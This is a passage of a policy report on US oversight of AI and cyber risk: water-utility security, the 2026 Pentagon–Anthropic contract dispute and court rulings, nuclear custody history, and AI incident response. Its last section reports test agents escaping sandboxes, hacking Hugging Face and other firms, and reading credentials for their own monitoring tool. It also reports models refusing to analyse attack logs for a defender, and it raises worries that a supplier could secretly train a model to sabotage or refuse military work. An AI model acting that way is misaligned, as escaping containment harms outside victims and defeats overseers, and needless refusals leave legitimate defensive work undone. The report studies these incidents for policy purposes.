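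Water utilities are much less prepared. Most of the country's 50,000 or so community water systems are small. In March 2023 the EPA told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Several states and industry groups sued, arguing that the agency lacked the authority and that utilities would struggle to pay, and the EPA withdrew the instruction that October. In May 2024 it reported that more than 70 per cent of the systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic security requirements. Some had never changed the passwords that came with their equipment. The EPA may have picked utilities it already suspected, so the rate for all water systems could be lower.

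A utility that has not changed its passwords needs somebody to do basic security work, and will get little from secret intelligence or from Gold Eagle's ranking of obscure flaws. The same is true of many rural hospitals, though they have one advantage over water utilities. Since 2023, makers of new internet-connected medical devices have had to show the US regulator how they will patch them. That rule puts the duty on a company with engineers instead of on the hospital, but it does not cover most older devices, which can stay in use for ten years or more.

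Gold Eagle could reach more of these small organisations through their suppliers. Many buy the same control systems, billing software or patient-record systems from a few companies, and one contractor may maintain systems for dozens of them. If the clearinghouse warned these firms early and paid part of the cost of installing fixes, one fix could protect hundreds of towns. It would first need to find the money, because the Treasury did not specifically request any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

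## When the defence ministry is also the customer

The US Defense Department buys AI from the companies whose models civilian agencies test. As a customer, it can demand changes to a company's terms and ban suppliers it does not trust. In early 2026 it did both to Anthropic, which had refused to let it use the Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump extended the ban to the whole government, and several civilian agencies dropped Claude within days. The NNSA, the nuclear security agency that had helped Anthropic test Claude, was among those that halted their work with it.

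### What a big buyer can demand

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Companies had to choose between military business and their own limits on use. Each company that dropped its limits made it easier for the department to replace one that kept them. In February Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that he had many other vendors who had never raised the company's concerns, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

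The department also has far more money than the civilian testers. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. If fully spent, that would average $100 million a year, ten times the annual budget of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. A company with few engineers who hold security clearances therefore has a financial reason to help the department before the testers.

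Buying also gives the department access to models. Before its staff can use a new Claude model, the department and its cloud providers run their own security tests and evaluations without Anthropic's supervision.

A company that loses the department as a customer can lose other business too. Anthropic feared that the full ban would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 corporate customers told it they were worried about the dispute.

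### How the dispute began

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Defense Department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms came to allow offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or enforce the limits technically. The department did not treat the limits as a security risk at the time, and it cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after vetting it for 18 months.

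In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the US defence department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its limits on Claude's use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, one on surveillance and one on weapons.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He objected to mass surveillance because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. For example, US agencies have bought location records from data brokers without a warrant. Analysts could never study millions of people's movements one by one, but an AI model could, perhaps without breaking any law. A promise to use Claude lawfully would therefore not have met his concern.

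On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Defense Department and similar users to phase it out. Hegseth then ordered the designation and announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department at about the same time.

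### What the designation means in law

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, which Anthropic (2026) had to challenge in separate courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence law of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Effect | Excludes a supplier from national security systems | Excludes a supplier from the technology purchases that the act covers |
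| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling in 2026 | Struck down, 27 August | Upheld by 2 to 1, 25 September |

Section 3252 is aimed at adversaries who might sabotage a national security system or secretly build harmful functions into it. These systems include those used for intelligence or to command forces. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, and tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered.

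The secretary can then keep the company out of these systems as a contractor or subcontractor. He cannot use section 3252 to stop other agencies from buying the company's products, or to stop military contractors from using them in unrelated work. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for his order banning all business with Anthropic.

### The department's case

Forces that plan around an AI model need to know that it will work in an emergency. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An officer under missile attack would have little time to wait for an answer.

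Michael also called Claude a "black box". Nobody can yet inspect a model and list everything it will do, so a supplier could secretly train the next version to refuse certain military work or do it badly. Tests might miss the change if it appeared only in rare situations. Models can also refuse requests when nobody has sabotaged them. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem.

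The department can also make a democratic argument, since voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but cannot remove a company's chief executive. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the department, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks a supplier should not keep control over lawful military uses of a product that missions depend on.

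### Anthropic's case

Anthropic replied that the law is aimed at saboteurs, whereas the company had stated its limits openly and offered to help the department move to another supplier. It also had no way to interfere with an operation, because Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a Claude model once the department installs it. Updating the model requires replacing it entirely, and the department can test the replacement and reject it.

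The government did not rebut this evidence. On 17 March Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. He dropped the claim a week later, and government lawyers eventually said real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

The department did not behave as if it feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, and he wanted to keep the service for up to six months even after the ban. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a new contract.

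The black-box argument is better, but government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models. The remaining argument was the department's distrust of Anthropic, which Michael's memo attributed partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Any customer may stop buying from a supplier it distrusts, and the department could have removed Claude and declined the next version without calling Anthropic a potential saboteur. The department argued that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor. That concern is fair, but Michael's memo did not mention it.

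### Two conflicting rulings

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the section 3252 designation and both bans on 26 March, and struck them down in August. She found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public statements and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk, and nothing in the record showed that Hegseth had considered milder measures. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

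Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit heard the other case because the 2018 act lets an excluded company petition that court within 60 days. In April the court refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court gave more weight to the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses.

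At the May hearing, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier were enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). They ruled for the department in September. In his opinion, quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed with her colleagues about whether Anthropic fitted the act's definition.

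Katsas's concern makes more sense if it is about a model refusing a task than about Anthropic switching the model off, which the company cannot do. But the department's own tests can find refusals, at least when they are common.

Because the rulings concern different laws, both can stand for now. The department may exclude Anthropic from its own purchases under the 2018 act. Other agencies may use Claude, and military contractors may do unrelated business with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing.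 That prediction is based on only three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive.

### The contract rules in NSPM-11

Trump put the department's main demands into general policy in June 2026, while both cases were in court. Under sections 2(c) and 3(b) of NSPM-11, his memorandum on national security AI, suppliers must not be able to disable or alter a system that forces depend on, and agencies may end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against the policy.

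Claude Gov already appears to meet the rule on disabling systems, given what Lin found about installed models. The rule matters more for models that run on a company's own servers, because the company can withdraw them overnight, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 after the Commerce Department's June export-control order. But the rule also removes a possible safeguard. If an installed model began to behave dangerously, its maker might be the first to understand why, yet only the defence department could switch it off.

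Ending a contract is a more proportionate response than a supply-chain-risk designation. It affects one agreement, and it does not require officials to treat an uncooperative supplier as if it were a saboteur. But "policy" covers more than law, so a supplier could lose its contract for limiting a use that Congress has never considered.

The Constitution still gives contractors some protection if officials use this power to punish criticism. The Supreme Court has held that judges should weigh a contractor's right to speak against the government's interest in getting its work done. Lin thought this test too lenient for a government-wide ban, but found that Anthropic would win under it anyway.

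### Who went on using Anthropic's models

Agencies reacted very differently after Lin suspended the bans and Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April. The right-hand column draws partly on news reports.

| Body | After Trump's order | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Belonged to a department that had 180 days to remove Claude | Began using Mythos in April and had the latest version by June |
| NASA | Ended at least some access | Began using Mythos in April |
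| Treasury | Removed Claude within a week | Launched a clearinghouse in July that planned to use Mythos |
| Commerce | Several offices removed Claude | Its testing centre had updated its agreement with Anthropic by early May |
| Homeland Security | Told staff to block Anthropic's tools | CISA, one of its agencies, still lacked Mythos weeks after its release |
| NNSA | Paused work that used Claude and sent Anthropic stop-work orders | Unclear |

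Lin's injunction allowed the civilian agencies to return, but it did not cover the designation under the 2018 act, which still applied to the Defense Department, including the NSA.

It is unclear which exception the NSA relied on. Trump's six-month phase-out would have covered its use of Mythos until late August. The agency may also have avoided the designation by not buying anything. The notice that Anthropic (2026) quotes in its petition concerns "covered procurements", and Anthropic was offering national security customers some free help with securing software. Either way, an intelligence agency inside the department was using Anthropic's most powerful model while the department's lawyers argued that the company was too risky to trust.

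### Did the dispute damage testing and security work?

The NNSA's stop-work orders are the clearest evidence of harm. The agency ordered a pause on any work it funded that used Anthropic's models. It is unclear from the court record whether this included the agency's nuclear safety testing of Claude, but a dispute about surveillance and weapons could easily have interrupted that unrelated work.

The block at Homeland Security may have contributed to CISA's late access to Mythos. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Lin had suspended Trump's order before Anthropic announced the model.

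Most cooperation resumed quickly. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before giving it to anyone outside the company, and Amodei had what he considered productive talks at the White House on 17 April. The company also kept giving the government early warning of its models' progress in code-breaking. Anthropic had its own reasons to help, including the hope of settling the dispute. Officials badly wanted Mythos, so a company with a less impressive model might have stayed shut out for longer.

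The dispute may have made other companies less candid. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" about how AI could go wrong. Trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. These groups had an interest in the outcome, and nobody has measured whether companies now tell officials less. But suppliers have a clear incentive to keep doubts about their products to themselves, since Amodei told a customer that his product was not reliable enough for a particular use and the customer then tried to exclude his company.

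### Does a buyer make a poor overseer?

Michael's role in the dispute is good evidence that it can. The department's regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a designation. Michael wrote the assessment instead, on 2 March, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He said his office had taken over such work for AI after a reorganisation, but the department had not changed the regulation. So the official seeking a concession from Anthropic also judged how dangerous the company was. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had a similar conflict of interest.

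Defenders of the department can reply that nobody has a stronger reason to demand reliable AI than the people whose lives depend on it. The department tests each Claude model with prompts that imitate real work and compares its answers with people's answers. It can also refuse to use a model until it is satisfied, whereas CAISSI can test a model only if the company agrees.

This argument is good for failures that would hurt the armed forces, such as a targeting system that mistakes friendly troops for the enemy, but much weaker when the harm falls on others. A surveillance system could work as the department wants and still violate the privacy of millions of Americans. A model could also be safe when trained officers use it but dangerous if sold to the public.

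The department should therefore keep testing what it buys, but should not be the only judge of the results. It could share its findings with CAISSI, which has no contract to negotiate. Hegseth could also enforce the regulation that Michael bypassed, so that the official negotiating with a company no longer assesses the risk that company poses.

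## Civilian control of nuclear technology

In 1946 the US Congress transferred the country's nuclear programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the nuclear materials and made and stored the bombs. The armed forces therefore relied on a civilian agency for their most powerful weapon. Successive presidents handed the bombs over to the armed forces, which had all the finished ones by 1967. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

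### The May-Johnson and McMahon bills

During the Second World War, the army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The War Department then drafted the May-Johnson bill, which would have put a part-time board in charge of nuclear research and production in peacetime. Serving officers could have sat on the board and held the two top full-time jobs under it, according to the Defense Department's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978).

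President Truman urged Congress in October 1945 to pass the bill quickly. General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project, testified that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* adds that three of the project's most famous physicists, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had misgivings.

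Many of their colleagues opposed the bill. According to a history by Y-12, the nuclear plant at Oak Ridge, scientists there wanted to exchange information freely again now that the war was over. The Nuclear Museum recounts that scientists in Chicago recruited a law professor, Edward Levi, who objected that the bill would have the government judge how research "can be best carried out". The scientists lobbied hard against the bill, and Truman withdrew his support before the end of November, according to the American Physical Society.

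On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge. In a letter to McMahon (Truman Library, 1946), Truman asked for a full-time commission "composed exclusively of civilians", although former officers could serve. He also wanted only the government to own and produce the material that fuels a bomb. He thought the disadvantages of a state monopoly were small compared with the danger of private ownership.

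Groves disliked the bill's security rules and its plan to keep bombs in civilian hands. He also thought that more eminent people would agree to serve on the commission if the job were part-time, according to Atomic Archive. Congress gave him some of what he wanted. After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, senators made the secrecy rules much tougher. Senator Arthur Vandenberg added a committee that let the armed forces follow the commission's work. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in June, the House passed it 265 to 79 in July, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

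McMahon's supporters presented the choice as one between civilian and military control. In *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, the historian Wellerstein (2012) thinks this was not entirely fair to the May-Johnson bill, which allowed officers to run the programme but did not require it. The scientists also got less than they wanted, since the law passed instead made leaking nuclear secrets punishable by long prison terms and, in the worst cases, death.

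### How the 1946 act worked

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* stated that nobody could yet determine how atomic energy would change civilian life and that Congress expected to revise the law. It still gave the Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country and of every plant that could make enough for a bomb. Anyone who already owned such material had to give it up for fair compensation.

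Congress divided the work among four bodies:

| Body | Members | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | Five full-time civilians, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate | Owned nuclear materials, made weapons, licensed civilian uses and controlled information |
| Military Liaison Committee | Representatives of the War and Navy Departments | Advised on military matters and could appeal against the commission's decisions |
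| General Advisory Committee | Nine civilians chosen by the president | Gave scientific and technical advice |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Nine senators and nine representatives | Handled all nuclear bills and oversaw the commission |

The law required the commission to keep the liaison committee informed and to consult it on anything the committee considered military, including how to make and store bombs and which information to release. The committee had no veto, but if it thought a decision harmed the armed forces, it could complain to the secretaries of war and the navy. Either secretary could take the dispute to the president, whose decision was final.

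The liaison committee also had to tell the commission about the armed forces' own nuclear work. In November 1947 the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, complained that nobody had told the commission about an upcoming military exercise involving nuclear weapons.

In October 1949, the General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered work on the bomb to go ahead three months later, and the scientists on the committee had no right of appeal.

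Congress was cautious about civilian uses too. Before the commission could license a practical use of atomic energy, it had to report on its likely social, economic and international effects. Congress then had 90 days to pass a law against that use.

The 1946 act also introduced the rule that nuclear secrets are restricted from the moment they exist. The rule covered data about designing weapons, producing bomb fuel and generating nuclear power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe.

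The government tested this rule in 1979, when it sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb that the author had put together from public sources. A judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. The courts have therefore never settled whether the government can keep a citizen's own deductions secret.

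### How the armed forces got the bombs

The law let the president deliver bombs to the armed forces whenever he thought national defence required it. But in April 1947 Truman was shocked to learn that the country had only about 13 bombs, none of them assembled.

The armed forces asked for custody (physical possession) of the bombs later that year. They argued that crews could not rely on a weapon they had never handled, and that a single chain of command should run from the president to the unit that would fight. Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. Inspecting stored bombs also helped his scientists improve the design.

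Both sides put their case to Truman on 21 July 1948, a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. According to Defense Secretary James Forrestal's diary (*Meeting at the White House*, National Security Archive, 1948), Lilienthal argued that the bomb was "not simply another weapon" because of its diplomatic consequences. The army secretary, Kenneth Royall, said it made no sense to spend 98 per cent of the atomic budget on weapons the country was not going to use.

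Lilienthal's notes, also in the National Security Archive (1948), suggest that this was unlikely to have reassured Truman, who doubted whether he could trust the military with the bomb. Lilienthal was not a neutral observer, but Truman did have strong feelings on the subject. CrimeReads reports that he had told the commissioners earlier that year, "I certainly don't want to have to use them again, ever." He turned down the transfer.

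The commission kept legal custody of the bombs but depended on the armed forces to inspect, maintain and guard them. At one storage site in about 1950, it had 11 employees alongside roughly 500 military personnel, and it had no plan for doing the work without them. Bradbury's argument about competence was no longer convincing, and presidents began to hand over the bombs to the armed forces in stages.

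| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| June 1950 | Truman gives the armed forces 90 bombs without nuclear cores for training, and soon sends other coreless bombs overseas |
| April 1951 | Truman approves the first transfer of nuclear cores, for use on Guam |
| June 1953 | Eisenhower sends cores to match the bombs already on ships and at some overseas bases |
| August 1955 | Eisenhower approves wider transfers, but the commission keeps weapons of more than 600 kilotons, about 40 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb |
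| April 1956 | Eisenhower agrees that the commission will automatically release its remaining weapons if a senior commander declares a defence emergency |
| February 1959 | The armed forces receive all the weapons stored at their bases and on their ships, including the largest |
| February 1967 | President Johnson orders the commission to hand over the remaining finished weapons |

The commission lost influence faster than the dates suggest. In 1951 its new chairman, Gordon Dean, learned at the White House that Truman had already approved the transfer to Guam. Dean saw this as the end of civilian responsibility for part of the war reserve, according to a commission paper attached to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*.

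From 1955 the commission posted civilian custodians at bomber bases and on ships to look after the largest weapons. The armed forces complained that this slowed them down and that a civilian on board could tip off spies about a ship's weapons. So from 1956 the commission appointed the ships' own captains as its custodians, which made naval officers responsible for guarding the weapons from the navy.

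Wellerstein gives three reasons for the change. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, so speed began to matter more. Later commissioners fought less hard than Lilienthal. Finally, early bombs had removable cores that civilians could store separately, while many later ones had the core sealed inside. He adds that designers could have kept the cores removable if civilian custody had been the priority.

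The growth of the stockpile also made separate custody harder. *United States Nuclear Weapons Deployments Abroad, 1950-1977* (Norris, 1999) puts the stockpile at 1,169 weapons in mid-1953 and 22,229 in mid-1961. By the time Eisenhower left office in January 1961, the armed forces held about 90 per cent of the weapons. When the commission gave up its last finished weapons in 1967, it expected to eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year.

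The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) concludes that civilian custody would have seriously weakened deterrence by the 1960s, when missiles had cut decision times from hours to minutes. The office was part of the Defense Department, which had won the argument over custody, but it is hard to see how civilian custody could have worked on a missile submarine. Wellerstein still thinks Truman and Lilienthal were right to distrust the armed forces' enthusiasm for the bomb in the early years, when a more casual attitude could have been disastrous.

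Civilians kept control over the use of nuclear weapons after they lost custody of them. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* stresses that the armed forces still needed the president's authority to fire the weapons they held. President Eisenhower weakened this rule by authorising commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain situations. In 1962 President Kennedy strengthened it by ordering coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Soldiers can hold and maintain a locked weapon but cannot set it off until somebody higher up sends the code.

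### The break with Britain

British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and in 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed to share its results. Most members of Congress did not know this when they voted on the Atomic Energy Act in 1946. McMahon later told Churchill that there would have been no act if he had seen the agreement.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 banned exchanging information with other countries, including allies, about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It treated weapons data as even more sensitive. In January 1947, British ministers decided to build their own bomb.

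The two governments resumed limited exchanges in 1948. Talks on a fuller agreement collapsed in early 1950 after British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime British team at Los Alamos who had spied for the Soviet Union. His arrest gave Americans a good reason to worry about British security. But the act could not have kept his most valuable wartime secrets from Moscow, because he had passed them on before it existed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about three years before Britain's first test in October 1952.

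Eisenhower asked Congress to relax the law after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. By then Britain was testing hydrogen bombs. Congress allowed the government to share weapon designs with an ally that had made substantial progress by itself, which in practice meant Britain. On 3 July 1958 the two countries signed an agreement that is still in force. American secrecy had delayed the British bomb and made it more expensive, but had not prevented it.

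The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models also hit allies, but only for 18 days, whereas Britain waited 12 years.

### Promoting and regulating nuclear power

The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954) kept the Atomic Energy Commission and its military and scientific committees but let companies own reactors under licence. Eisenhower wanted the commission to encourage industry to develop nuclear power (*Atomic Energy Acts*). The commission also had to decide whether reactors were safe, so a strict safety decision could slow the growth of the industry it was trying to build.

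The conflict affected what the commission told the public. In the mid-1960s its researchers updated a 1957 study of the worst possible reactor accident and found that an accident at one of the larger reactors then planned could do much more damage than the 1957 study had estimated. The commission did not release the work until 1973. By then critics had spent years attacking its radiation and reactor safety rules as too weak.

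Congress's joint committee sometimes provided a check. In 1959 it persuaded the Defense Department to declassify a report on fallout from weapons tests. According to a document in the National Security Archive, the report showed that radioactive debris was falling from the stratosphere much faster than the commission had predicted. The committee could challenge the secrecy because its members could read the report. But many of them strongly supported nuclear power, so they were less likely to challenge the commission over reactors.

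In October 1974 President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which split up the Atomic Energy Commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission began licensing and inspecting civilian reactors in January 1975. Another new agency, the Energy Research and Development Administration, took over research and weapons production and became part of the Energy Department in 1977. This is why the Energy Department now has the experts who test AI models for nuclear risks.

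The split removed the regulator's reason to be lenient with the industry, but may have given it a reason to be too cautious. The public blames a regulator for an accident, but seldom for a useful reactor that was never built. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to update its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

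### Does the comparison with AI work?

The government already owned the nuclear technology that Congress was dividing up in 1946. The army had the bombs, the factories and most of the secrets, so Truman could transfer them by executive order. Today's frontier AI models belong to private companies. To copy the 1946 act, Congress would have to buy the models and the data centres that run them at a fair price. It would also have to keep or replace the engineers, who could resign.

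Nuclear technology and AI also differ greatly in their civilian uses. There was no nuclear power industry to disrupt in 1946, so Congress could study each new use before allowing it. People already use AI for purposes ranging from homework to medical research, and a 90-day wait for each new use would be impractical. A rule that made AI research secret as soon as somebody thought of it would also come too late, because researchers have already published much of the basic knowledge.

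Some writers still find the nuclear comparison useful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government will end up running the most advanced AI project, much as it ran the Manhattan Project, because the technology will be too dangerous to leave to a start-up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes tracking advanced AI chips as governments track bomb fuel, but warns that an AI Manhattan Project could provoke rivals to sabotage it.

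Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. They think limits on who can build powerful AI would be hard to enforce because so many people have the knowledge. They also think such limits would leave society dependent on a few companies. They would put more effort into making society resilient to misuse. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House argued in 2023 that even the international system for governing nuclear technology would not work for AI.

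The critics are right about ownership and secrecy. Their case is weaker for chips, which are physical objects that officials can count, and for models that only a few companies can afford to train. But a chip that trains a dangerous model can also run a hospital's software, and tracking chips would not prevent the theft of a finished model.

The committees of 1946 would be easier to adapt because they do not depend on who owns the technology. The Military Liaison Committee gave the armed forces a way to challenge a civilian decision-maker. The roles are reversed for covered AI models, where the NSA decides and civilian officials only advise. Congress could give CISA and CAISI the liaison committee's rights to see relevant information, object in writing and have a cabinet secretary take the dispute to the president. It could also set a short deadline for appeals so that they would not delay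 an urgent warning.

A new joint committee could demand documents such as the unpublished testing framework, and its members could read the secret parts. Congress would need to appoint some members who are sceptical of the AI industry, or the committee might become as protective of that industry as the old joint committee was of nuclear power.

CAISI also has a mild form of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest, since its official aims have included promoting American AI as well as testing it. The conflict matters less while CAISI has no power to regulate. If Congress decides to give it that power, Congress should first move the promotional work to another part of the Commerce Department.

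CAISSI's small staff is a more immediate problem. The Atomic Energy Commission had a strong law, a large budget and legal ownership of every bomb, yet its control of the stockpile weakened once soldiers did most of the work. CAISSI has none of these advantages. If it relies on the NSA to run the difficult tests, a formal right to object will be of little use, because its staff will not know when to object.

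## Who takes charge in an AI emergency

No single US body is in charge of AI emergencies. If an AI agent attacked company networks, officials would probably follow a 2016 plan for cyberattacks, in which the FBI investigates, CISA helps the victims and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence. The armed forces could contribute people, equipment and contracts, but they are generally not allowed to act as police. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems. The companies involved handled most of the visible response.

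### The 2016 plan for cyberattacks

President Obama set out the plan in July 2016 in Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41). He divided the federal response to a cyberattack into three jobs:

- The Justice Department, acting through the FBI, finds out who is responsible, collects evidence and tries to stop them.
- The Department of Homeland Security, now acting through CISA, helps victims repair the damage and warns others at risk.
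- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence brings together what the agencies know about the attackers.

The first two jobs can conflict. Investigators may want to watch an intruder and preserve evidence, while the victim wants the intruder out at once. Watching is riskier if the intruder is an AI agent that can copy itself to new networks within minutes.

The agencies form a Unified Coordination Group for a "significant" incident, meaning one likely to harm national security, the economy or public health. They formed one in December 2020, after Russian spies entered federal networks through SolarWinds software. The group agrees on priorities and shares information, but it cannot give orders to companies, and each agency keeps its own chain of command.

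US officials grade cyber incidents from zero ("white") to five ("black"). Level five means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. Matthews explains in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* that CISA published a draft update of the detailed response plan in December 2024 and took comments until February 2025. It has apparently not issued a final version.

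PPD-41 still seems to be in force, but the bodies it relies on have changed. CISA has lost about a third of its staff. In August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced plans to fold the centre that handled its role under the directive into other offices. The directive also predates CAISI and gives it no role.

### The breaches of mid-2026

On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to law enforcement. The company did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, according to The Record. The models had escaped from a test environment, apparently while trying to complete a test of their hacking ability.

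OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that around late May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided not to stop the test. The agents later got into OpenAI's systems too, where they could read credentials for that monitoring tool.

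Accounts differ on when OpenAI realised its agent was responsible for the hack. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that two people told Reuters it was on 16 July, after Hugging Face's announcement. The timeline summarised in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* gives a later date. In that version, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether OpenAI was one of the victims. It made the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face for help cancelling some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

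Hugging Face also had trouble analysing the attack. Two of Anthropic's models refused to read the records because the records contained real attack commands. Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face then used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which anyone can download and which had no such restriction.

The federal government did little in public. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI contacted it about the attack. Revell (2026) reported that the White House was monitoring the incident, but The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had told any federal agency. There is no public sign that agencies formed a coordination group. They may not have needed one, since Hugging Face had already contained the attack.

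Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during tests. In September it emerged that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems on separate occasions because of similar defects in its test environment (Geller 2026, *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*).

An OpenAI agent had also entered an Australian government portal for health statistics in June. *Rogue OpenAI agent targeted Australian government site* (Jones, 2026) reports that the agent reached non-public files but no personal information. OpenAI told the authorities on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the breach, and the prime minister's office had heard by 15 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the company for its slow response, though OpenAI may not have known about the breach for some of that time.

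The White House worked with companies on safety measures that it did not publish, and lawmakers called its strategy "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). State officials acted more openly. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and others told the company to keep its records.

In October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test powerful agents. They include protecting monitoring tools, shutting down unwanted activity, checking containment before restarting an agent and notifying the government. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. An agent that follows a criminal's orders falls outside this definition, so responders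 may not know at first whether the guidance applies.

### An invented emergency: detection and verification

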